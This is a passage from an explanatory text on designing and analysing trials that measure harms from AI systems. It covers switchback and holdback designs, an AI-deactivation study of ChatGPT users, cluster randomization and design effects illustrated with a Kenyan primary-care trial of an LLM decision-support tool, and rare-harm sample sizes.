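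In the simplest case, the whole effect appears at once and leaves nothing behind for later periods. With T periods, the share of units that should have the system in period t is then

(2t − 1) / (2T)

Suppose a company has 800 clinics and four periods. The formula gives 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, so 100 clinics have the system in the first period and 200 more join in each later period, with 100 still waiting at the end. Every period then contains clinics with and without the system, unlike the first and last periods of the three-clinic schedule.

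The schedule staggers the clinics' start dates to keep some of the precision of two kinds of comparison. Comparing clinics within one period is most precise when half of them have the system, and comparing a clinic with itself over time is most precise when it starts using the system halfway through the trial. If every clinic started halfway through, no period would include clinics both with and without the system.

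Many harms build up over several periods, which changes the best schedule. Few clinics should start at first, many in the middle, and few again near the end. A clinic that starts in the last period provides data only on the immediate effect, while one that starts in the first has no earlier results to compare with its later ones. Clinics that start in the middle provide both earlier results and data on delayed effects. The exact best schedule is generally too hard to compute for large problems, so Xiong, Athey and colleagues propose one that comes close.

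This calculation accounts only for precision, not for the people harmed if the system turns out to be dangerous. Starting with an eighth of all clinics might be reckless for an untested diagnostic tool, so the company could run a small pilot first and apply the formula afterward. Xiong, Athey and colleagues also study an adaptive version, in which researchers look at the data after each period and decide whether to continue. For safety work, being able to stop early may matter more than a slightly narrower confidence interval, provided the analysis accounts for the repeated looks at the data.

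### Switchback

In a switchback experiment, a whole service alternates between using the system and not using it. Suppose a city wants to test an AI system that assigns ambulances to emergency calls. If each call were randomly assigned to be handled with or without the AI, the AI could send the nearest ambulances to its own calls and leave the others waiting longer. The AI would then look good partly because it made the control group worse off.

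To avoid this, the city divides the trial into blocks of time and randomly chooses whether the AI system is on or off in each block, so all callers in a block depend on the same dispatch system. It records how long urgent patients wait and subtracts the average wait in the off blocks from the average wait in the on blocks.

In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) analysed this method with data from a ride-hailing company. They aimed to estimate the difference between deploying a change to everyone indefinitely and not deploying it at all, which is the comparison needed to measure a safety effect when people affect one another.

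The main difficulty is carryover, the influence of one block on the next. When the city turns the AI system off, its ambulances are still wherever the system sent them, so results early in the off block partly reflect the system's decisions. Longer blocks reduce this bias, but fewer of them fit in a trial. A two-week trial can have 336 one-hour blocks but only 14 one-day blocks, and with so few, a single bad storm can distort the result.

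An effect can change direction over time. For example, Xiong, Chin and Taylor note that higher prices at busy times put off riders immediately but gradually attract more drivers, which shortens the wait. Across the company's earlier experiments, 68% of the estimated effects changed sign depending on how long the treatment had lasted. The best design they tested used blocks of random length that averaged about twice the company's usual length. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by 33%. Balancing the on and off blocks across times of day and days of the week helped most.

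The ambulances will be back in their usual places within hours, so analysts could discard the data from just after each switch, but that doesn't work for lasting harms. Suppose each week with an AI assistant lowers a radiologist's score on a test of unaided skill by one point, and the lost skill never returns. Over six weeks, the assistant is randomly set to off, on, on, off, on, off. The total loss at the end of each week is then 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 points. It averages 2 points in the on weeks and about 1.7 in the off weeks, so the estimated harm is a third of a point. A radiologist who used the assistant for all six weeks would have lost 6 points.

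With a different order, the assistant could seem to protect the radiologist's skill. If the three on weeks came first, the loss would average 2 points in the on weeks and 3 in the off weeks. Dependence can also mislead, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may be miserable when it disappears, and in a switchback that misery would look like evidence that the chatbot is good for them. If the harm does not fade, no gap between blocks is long enough, so the design suits only effects that come and go quickly.

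*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) reports a simulation that favours switchbacks when carryover is the main threat. But the simulated carryover comes from recent treatment on an online platform, such as the effect of one period's recommendations on the next. The choice of design also depends heavily on the setting. On public datasets, the paper's method selected randomization by user for advertising, switchbacks for one recommendation system, and randomization by cluster for another.

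Crossover trials apply a similar idea to individuals, who use both systems in random order. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* lists one in which 160 people in outpatient care used two AI scribes. Burnout fell from its starting level with both scribes and differed little between them. Only the comparison between scribes was randomized, and the fall from the starting level is a before-and-after comparison. If relief from the first phase lasted into the second, the difference between the scribes would look smaller than it really was.

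### Long-term holdback

To measure harms that develop slowly, a company can release a system to nearly everyone but withhold it from a small random group for months or years. The company selects this holdback group, perhaps 1% of accounts, before launch and continues to withhold the system from it even after the system becomes the default. On dates set in advance, the company sends the same questionnaire to the holdback group and the other users and compares the results.

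If the holdback group lacks one feature but gets every other update, the difference between the groups is the effect of that feature. If the group stays on the original version throughout, the difference is the total effect of all the updates, including small increases in harm that a series of A/B tests would miss. Keeping people on an old version is harder, because the company has to maintain it and could hardly withhold a fix for a serious security or safety flaw. Once both groups have the fix, the comparison no longer measures its effect.

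A 1% holdback can give a fairly precise estimate if the company has many users. Suppose a company has a million users, holds back 10,000 and surveys everyone. Random error comes mostly from the smaller group, so the trial is about as precise as one with two equal groups of 19,800. If 20 in 1,000 people score above the distress threshold, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 per 1,000 on either side of the estimated difference between the groups. The trial could therefore detect a large increase in distress, but not a small one or a change in a rare event such as a suicide attempt.

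The most obvious way a holdback can fail is that users who lack a popular feature may cancel their accounts. Those who remain may care less about the product or have fewer alternatives, so the company should follow everyone it originally assigned, including people who have left. This usually means contacting them outside the product. The company should also decide at the start when the holdback will end and how large a difference between the groups would end it early.

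### Randomized withdrawal

Once most people use a system, researchers may struggle to find new users. They can instead recruit current users, measure their outcomes, and then ask a random group to stop using the system for a fixed time. Comparing this group with the users who continue gives the effect of stopping. Measuring outcomes again after everyone is free to return can show whether the effect lasts.

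In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The researchers assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The control group took a one-day break instead of none so that fewer of its members would drop out or guess what answers the researchers hoped for.

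A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. The researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device and asked participants whether they had used other assistants. The 14-day group received $80 each if they complied, while controls received $5.71 each for their one day. Everyone could earn another $22.25 for completing the surveys. Among people who finished the two-week study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group complied fully.

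Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3.

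People in the 14-day group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The researchers found no significant effect on working time, emotional state or general psychological wellbeing within the two weeks.

Dropout is the most serious weakness. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the control group had stopped answering. Two weeks later, 442 of the original 625 completed a follow-up survey, and dropout had risen to 24% and 34%. The difference in payment may explain part of the gap, since people expecting $80 had more reason to stay.

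Unequal dropout could bias the result in either direction. The study would understate the benefit of stopping if the loneliest controls left, because the remaining controls would be less lonely than the full group, and overstate it if contented controls lost interest and left. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods that allow for dropout related to the data they had recorded, and their alternative analysis of the two-week results gave similar estimates. These methods cannot correct for dropout caused by a change in loneliness since the person's last survey.

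The follow-up estimate was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations, but it is unclear whether the effect outlasted the break from AI or whether some people were still partly avoiding AI. People in the 14-day group reported that they were still using AI less than the controls were, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

### Whether removing AI reverses the effect of introducing it

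It is tempting to conclude that if giving up AI lowers loneliness by 0.10, taking it up must have raised loneliness by 0.10. Let N be a person's loneliness if they had never used AI, U their loneliness if they keep using it, and S their loneliness if they have used it and then stop. Then

effect of introducing AI = U − N

effect of stopping = S − U

These are equal and opposite only if S = N, that is, if people who stop using AI return to where they would have been without it.

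They may not fully recover in two weeks. Someone who drifted away from friends over two years of heavy use cannot rebuild those friendships that quickly. In that case S is higher than N, and the experiment understates what AI did to them. Lost skills would create the same problem in a study of work. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which would fit a harm that accumulates. But the study did not randomize how long people had used it, and long-standing users may differ in other ways.

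The break could also have its own benefits. A two-week challenge gives people something new to talk about, and they may be happy to ask a colleague for help when they have an unusual excuse. S could then be lower than N, and the experiment would overstate the effect of introducing AI. The two errors might not cancel out.

The experiment also left out people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, such as those who need it for work. Trials that introduce AI have the opposite problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that these trials can study only new adopters, and that experiments like theirs may become more necessary as fewer non-users remain.

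*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial in which people texted either a randomly chosen stranger or a supportive chatbot every day. Loneliness fell among those who texted a stranger, but not among those who used the chatbot. This is some evidence against chatbots as a remedy for loneliness, but it does not show that they cause it. The trial also tested a companion for daily chats, which is a different product from an assistant that people use mostly for work.

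### A randomized trial without an AI-free group

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together, combined three chat modes with three types of conversation to make nine groups of about 109 people each. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could compare only different ways of using one.

The lack of significant differences between the groups does not rule out small effects. With the conversation types combined, each mode has about 327 people. Without adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two modes would be about ±0.15 standard deviations around the estimate. An effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found could easily go undetected.

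The analysis also matters. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper (March 2025) adjusted its estimates of the assigned conditions' effects for how long people used the chatbot. Those estimates differ from the results in the revised version.

Such an adjustment can undo the benefit of randomization. Suppose an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer. Among those who talk for 20 minutes a day, the text group then contains unusually keen users and the voice group contains more ordinary ones, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

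For a related reason, the finding that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse does not show that using it more caused the difference. Suppose 300 of 900 participants have a bad month after the trial starts, because of a break-up or a move to a new city. They end the month much lonelier than the others, and they talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day instead of 5. Heavy users will then be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not help, because heavy and light users were equally lonely then.

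MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, the trial's first author, was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm. The association could still be partly causal. To find out, researchers would have to randomize something that changes how much people use the chatbot, such as a daily time limit.

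## Clusters and sample size, with a trial in Kenyan clinics

When researchers randomize whole clinics or schools instead of individuals, each clinic or school is a cluster. People in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so 9,000 patients in clusters may provide only as much information as 6,000 patients randomized individually. A company that overlooks this will plan too small a trial and report the result with too much confidence.

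### Why people in a cluster carry less information

Suppose a health system gives an AI tool to one clinic but not to another, and follows 1,000 patients at each. The clinic with the tool also has a better laboratory, so its staff miss fewer diagnoses. Following another 1,000 patients at each clinic would measure the gap more precisely, but the gap would still combine the effects of the tool and the laboratory. The health system needs more clinics to separate the two effects.

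The intracluster correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients at different clinics. If ρ is 1, everyone at a clinic has the same outcome, so measuring more than one patient there adds no information.

Let m be the number of people in each cluster and σ² the variance of the outcome from person to person. The average of m independent people has a variance of σ²/m. In a cluster, each person's outcome also tends to move with those of the other m − 1 people, which makes the average less stable:

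variance of a cluster's average = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the sample a trial needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with 20 people per cluster and a ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the trial needs almost twice as many people as one that assigns individuals.

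Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. If a chatbot company randomizes 40 regions with 25,000 users each, and ρ is 0.001, the design effect is 26. The company's million users then provide about as much information as 38,000 users assigned individually.

### Why more clusters help more than larger ones

Dividing the size of a cluster by its design effect gives its effective sample size, which is the number of independent people who would provide the same amount of information. With a ρ of 0.03, a clinic with 20 patients has an effective sample size of about 13, one with 100 has 25, and one with 1,000 has 32. A clinic's effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 33. Opening a second clinic with 20 patients therefore adds slightly more information than following 80 extra patients at the first.

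*How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this can matter, using a trial of a rapid test for group B streptococcus, a bacterium that women can pass to their babies during birth. The researchers wanted 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of women prescribed antibiotics. Assigning women individually would have required about 228 per group, but they had to assign hospitals, and they expected a ρ of 0.03.

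| Hospitals per group | Women per hospital | Women in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,383 | 19,362 |
| 9 | 103 | 1,854 |
| 15 | 28 | 840 |

Adding two hospitals to each group cuts the total number of women by more than 90%. With six hospitals per group, the trial would be too small however many women it enrolled, because six hospitals provide at most as much information as 200 independent women, and the trial needs 228. A planner can find the minimum number of clusters per group by multiplying ρ by the number of people each group would need under individual assignment.

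Adding clusters also costs money. In the streptococcus trial, each hospital needed a rented testing machine, and the researchers settled on ten hospitals per group with about 85 women each. An AI company can turn on its software at another clinic almost for free, but someone still has to train the staff and connect the software to the clinic's records.

### Choosing what to randomize

Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise researchers to randomize the smallest units that will work. For example, randomizing wards instead of hospitals usually gives a trial more units, and so more statistical power from the same patients. The main reason to use larger units is that people in a control ward may pick up the intervention from a treated ward next door.

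Hemming and Taljaard think researchers worry too much about this and too little about recruitment. If staff recruit patients after learning which clinics have the AI tool, they may invite different kinds of people at clinics with the tool than at clinics without it. This can bias the results in either direction. Researchers usually address the problem by recruiting patients before the random draw, or by using recruiters who don't know the clinic's assignment.

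The choice of unit also matters when a company assigns individual users but counts replies instead of people. Suppose an A/B test has 100,000 users in which each receives 50 replies, and a grader marks each reply as acceptable or not. Some users talk about distressing subjects far more than others, so ρ might be 0.2. The design effect is then 10.8, and the five million replies provide about as much information as 460,000 independent ones. An analyst who treated the replies as independent would report a confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

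### Small numbers of clusters

With only a few clusters, chance can easily put the better clinics in one group. Hemming and Taljaard give eight clusters, four per group, as the minimum for a parallel trial. There are 70 ways to divide eight clinics into two groups of four. If all four clinics with AI did worse than all four without it, the probability of a split that extreme in either direction by chance alone would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three clinics per group there are only 20 splits, so even the most extreme result has a probability of 10% and cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

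Standard formulas also give confidence intervals that are too narrow when a trial has few clusters. Hemming and Taljaard recommend a correction for trials with fewer than about 40 clusters. In a trial of eight clusters, a simple version of the correction makes the interval about 25% wider.

Researchers can reduce the risk of a chance imbalance between groups by stratifying, which means sorting clusters into similar sets and randomizing within each set. A health system might separate its large clinics from its small ones and randomly give the tool to half of each. Stratifying on too many characteristics undoes this benefit, because some sets will contain only one clinic and can't be balanced. The analysis also has to adjust for the characteristics used to stratify.

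The simple design effect assumes clusters of equal size, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* points out, but clinics are rarely the same size. In the simulations in *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, the change in the number of clusters needed because of unequal sizes ranged from a 2% decrease to a 64% increase. Hemming and Taljaard suggest using 25% more clusters to protect against the effects of unequal sizes.

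### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care facilities in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. As an officer fills in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes. The officer sees a green light for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, along with advice the officer can ignore.

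NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the tool helped. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, she heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The case shows that the tool can catch a serious problem, but measuring how often it changes patients' outcomes requires a trial.

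In a trial in Kenyan clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with an AI decision support tool and 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They didn't randomize by patient because an officer who used the tool for one patient might apply what they learned to another who was assigned to care without it. Randomizing by facility would have separated the groups better but left only 16 clusters.

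The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and two physicians then judged each reported event. None of them knew which group a patient was in.

The researchers planned for 100 officers with about 90 patients each and assumed a design effect of 1.5. From these figures we can work out the intracluster correlation they must have had in mind:

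1.5 = 1 + (90 − 1)ρ

ρ = 0.5 / 89 ≈ 0.006

They were therefore assuming that differences between officers accounted for less than 1% of the variation in treatment failure. Even that small share reduced the effective sample size from the planned 9,000 patients to 6,000. If they had randomized the 16 facilities instead and ρ had been the same, each cluster would have had about 560 patients, the design effect would have been about 4.2, and the effective sample size would have been about 2,200.

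Running the trial for longer would have helped only up to a point. With a ρ of 0.006, one officer's patients provide at most as much information as about 180 independent patients, however many the officer sees. The limit for all 103 officers together is about 18,000 independent patients.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted estimate disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with AI. The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool, but the trial's main estimate, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, is favourable. When failures are this rare, 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer of them with AI.

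The estimate of 0.77 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between facilities and between officers. Such an adjustment can matter a great deal here, because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the facilities. These five had some of the largest imbalances:

| Facility | Patients in the AI group | Patients in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
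| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Langata | 64 | 221 |

An imbalance like this can reverse a result. In an invented example, one clinic has sicker patients than the other, and the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 failures in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) |
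| Both clinics together | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients who had it were at the clinic with more failures. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues don't give this explanation. It is an inference from the patient numbers, and checking it would require the number of failures in each group at each facility. Differences between officers may also have contributed. With only about 100 failures per group, two or three officers with many failures could noticeably shift the raw rate, whereas the model attributes some of the excess to the officers.

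Stratifying by facility would probably have reduced the problem. Agweyu and colleagues describe assigning officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the overall totals close to even, but they do not describe balancing the groups within each facility. The average facility had only six or seven officers. If six officers were each assigned by coin toss, they would divide evenly less than a third of the time. Officers also see different numbers of patients, so dividing the officers evenly would not have guaranteed an even split of patients. *Design effect in multicenter studies* explains that the effect of clustering on a trial's precision depends on how the groups are distributed across its centres. When every centre has the same mix of both groups, differences between centres largely cancel out.

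The adjusted estimate deserves more weight than the raw one because it relies more on comparisons between patients at the same facility. But the adjustment changes the direction of the result, which is a reason for caution. The adjusted estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in failures to a slight increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more.

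They also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model behind those estimates pulls each facility towards the overall average. The estimates for facilities with few patients therefore depend partly on results from the others.

The interval is wider than the raw numbers of failures would have produced if all the patients had been independent. The difference in width corresponds to a design effect of roughly 1.4, so the planned value of 1.5 seems to have been reasonable. Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the imprecision to fewer failures than they had expected, but the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, the same rate they had used to plan the trial. The larger problem is that they planned it to detect a halving of failures, and the tool's effect, if it has one, is probably smaller.

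The evidence of better notes is much clearer. Physicians graded 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with AI. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in how they treated the patient.

### Patients missing from the analysis

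A configuration error gave some control officers access to AI Consult and affected 45 consultations before staff corrected it. That is about 1% of the number of patients in the control group, too few to dilute the estimate much.

Agweyu and colleagues also left 254 patients out of the primary analysis, 130 from the AI group and 124 from the control group, which is harder to interpret. They call the analysis intention-to-treat, and in the methods section they say that they kept consultations that departed from the protocol in it and removed them only from a separate per-protocol analysis. In the results section, however, they say that they excluded the 254 because of possible confusion over which group these patients belonged to. In the journal version's flow diagram, they instead label the 254 as patients who saw several officers from the same group, in which case their group should not have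 been in doubt.

The diagram also lists patients whom the researchers had removed earlier: 306 seen by officers from both groups, 570 seen by officers who had not consented to the trial, and 13 with no matching electronic record. Together with the 254, they make up about 11% of the patients who had agreed to take part.

Excluding people for something that happens after randomization can bias a trial. Suppose a red alert prompts an officer to call in a colleague. Dropping everyone who saw two officers would then remove some of the most worrying cases from the AI group but leave similar cases in the control group. The nearly equal numbers excluded from the two groups, 130 and 124, suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. At the usual failure rate, only about five of the excluded patients would have had a treatment failure, which would hardly change the result. But patients who see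 several officers may be sicker than average, so an analysis that includes the 254 would be worth publishing.

The per-protocol analysis also gives an odds ratio of 0.77, but this does not resolve the question because the analysis excludes the same 254 patients and differs from the primary analysis by only 33 people, all in the control group.

### Why harmful advice is not the same as a safety effect

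Before the trial, officers at the same clinics used an earlier version of AI Consult, which they opened by pressing a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked physicians to review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine.

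This number is worrying, and useful to anyone who wants to improve the tool, but it doesn't measure a safety effect. The review counted bad advice, which harms a patient only if someone acts on it. The physicians judged that officers followed the harmful recommendation fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and ignored it in the other 48. A check of follow-up records found no resulting harm to patients.

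The review also had no control group. The officers' first notes raised safety concerns in 37% of the consultations, before the tool had given any advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that in many of them the tool had endorsed a test or treatment the officer had already chosen, so the patient would probably have received it anyway. In 118 other consultations, the tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in the officer's notes. Subtracting 67 from 118 would not give the net benefit, because the cases differ in severity and nobody knows what the officers would have done later in the visit without the tool.

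Officers also chose when to press the button, which they did in 47% of consultations. If they saved it for difficult patients, the rate of harmful advice could be higher than across all visits. The trial avoided this problem because the tool ran automatically for every officer in the AI group.

The review still showed that officers followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones, a warning sign that the trial's main result could not reveal. The reason is unclear, but a company could investigate it and perhaps change how the tool presents its advice.

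### Rare harms and the rule of three

During the trial, 33 serious adverse events occurred (27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths). Independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of them. The tool could still carry some risk, because a harm that affects 1 patient in 5,000 could easily fail to appear among 4,693 patients.

A simple calculation gives the highest risk that fits such a result. If each person has a probability p of being harmed, the probability that nobody is harmed among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3. So if researchers see no events among n people, they can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about

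3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,600. Penda's clinics handled 78,366 consultations in the three months that the earlier review covered. If the tool ran in all of them, a risk of 1 in 1,600 would mean about 50 serious events every three months.

The bound is weaker for smaller groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a work on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as an age band. Only 64 patients over 55 were in the AI group, so the bound for them is close to 5%. Similarly, the earlier review found no harm among the 67 patients whose officers followed bad advice, which is still consistent with a risk of up to about 4.5% for such patients.

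Clustering weakens the bound further, because the rule assumes that people's outcomes are independent. With a design effect of 1.5, the 4,693 patients provide as much information as about 3,100 independent patients, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000. Researchers can't estimate the intracluster correlation of an event that never happened, so they have to assume a value. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports no varnish-related adverse events among young children and gives the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

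A low count can also result from a poor search for events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The researchers in Kenya followed patients for 14 days, which is too short to see most of the consequences of a missed cancer.

The rule of three works only for harms that reviewers can attribute to the AI. If a tool recommends ten times the correct dose and the patient collapses, reviewers can see the connection. But if it makes officers slightly slower to refer children with pneumonia, each hospitalization will look like an ordinary case. To detect that kind of harm, researchers have to compare the number of hospitalizations in the two groups.

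### How many people a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the rate of a harm without the AI and p₂ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which makes (z₁ + z₂)² about 7.85. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the sample.

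| Change in the rate of harm | People per group at 80% power, before any design effect |
|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% to 1.54% | 12,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million |

The first row is the change the Kenyan trial was meant to detect. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 and allowing for 10% of patients to drop out gives about 7,700 people in total, so the target of 9,000 left some room. The second row is a 23% reduction, close to the trial's adjusted estimate. Detecting it would take about 39,000 patients if the design effect stayed at 1.5. That would require about 430 officers with 90 patients each, four times as many officers as the trial had.

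Deaths and hospitalizations are rarer still. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH, the trial's nonprofit sponsor, hired two academics to calculate how many more patients it would take to study serious adverse events. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many would take more than three years at the original trial's pace.

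A doubling from 1 in 10,000 would be even harder to detect. Even without clustering, the two groups would need about 470,000 patients in total, which is every consultation at Penda's 16 facilities for 18 months. Clustering would make detection impossible with the same staff, because even if ρ were just 0.001, the trial would need at least 235 officers in each group, and it had about 50 in each. The true correlation for such a rare event might be lower, since it depends partly on how common the outcome is, but planners would be unwise to count on that.

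A large consumer service could enroll 470,000 people, which was less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. It could also assign users individually, which removes most of the clustering. The earlier A/B test example, with 50,000 users per group, was too small to detect a rise in mental health crises from 0.07% to 0.084% of users. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 616,000 users per group. Both groups together would make up about a quarter of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

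Even such a company would find it hard to detect small changes in very rare harms. It would need 8.6 million people in total for the last row of the table, and it would have to find out what happened to all of them. Ratings are easy to count at that scale, but most services cannot tell when a user has been hospitalized.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

In the Kenyan trial's analysis of serious events, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide enough to include both a 70% reduction in the odds and a near doubling.

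About 0.37% of the control group had a serious event. If the tool had doubled that rate, a trial of this size with a design effect of 1.5 would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. If the tool had raised the rate by half, the chance would have been less than one in five. Failing to find a significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the tool is safe.

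Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. They are less careful in the summary, where they write that "LLM assistance was safe". Many people who cite the trial will probably read only the summary. It would be more accurate to say that reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool, and that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase in hospitalizations or deaths.

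The mistake is an old one in medicine. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

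Researchers who want to claim safety should report the interval and say whether its worst end would be acceptable, preferably against a limit set before the trial. For the Kenyan tool, the worst end is nearly twice the odds of death or hospitalization, which no health system would knowingly accept in exchange for better notes. The estimate itself is slightly lower odds with the tool, and the interval does not show that the tool is dangerous. Penda could reasonably keep using it while continuing to count serious events.

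Combining trials can also help. Altman and Bland recall that only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognize the benefit because most of the individual results looked negative. Clinic networks that are each too small to study rare harms could pool their results, as long as they define serious events the same way and test reasonably similar tools.

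## Contamination: controls who get AI anyway and effects that spread

The sample sizes above assume that the control group goes without AI and that people who have it affect nobody else. Both assumptions can fail. Someone waiting for one company's assistant can use a competitor's instead, or may work next to a colleague who already has the assistant. In the Kenyan trial, an access error gave controls the tool in only about 1% of cases, but with a consumer product, a third of the control group could easily be using something similar.

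### How dilution works

Suppose a company offers an AI assistant to a random half of the people in a trial. In the group with the offer, 60% use an AI assistant regularly. So do 35% of the control group, who have found a competitor's product. Using either assistant raises the rate of severe distress by 4 per 1,000. The trial will find a much smaller difference, because

intention-to-treat effect = difference in use between the groups × effect on people whose use changed

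1 per 1,000 = (0.60 − 0.35) × 4 per 1,000

Suppose each group has 10,000 people. About 3,500 would use an assistant with or without the company's offer, and 4,000 would not use one either way, so the offer doesn't affect their distress. It changes the behaviour of the other 2,500. At 4 extra cases of distress per 1,000, those 2,500 people have 10 extra cases, which is 1 per 1,000 across the whole group.

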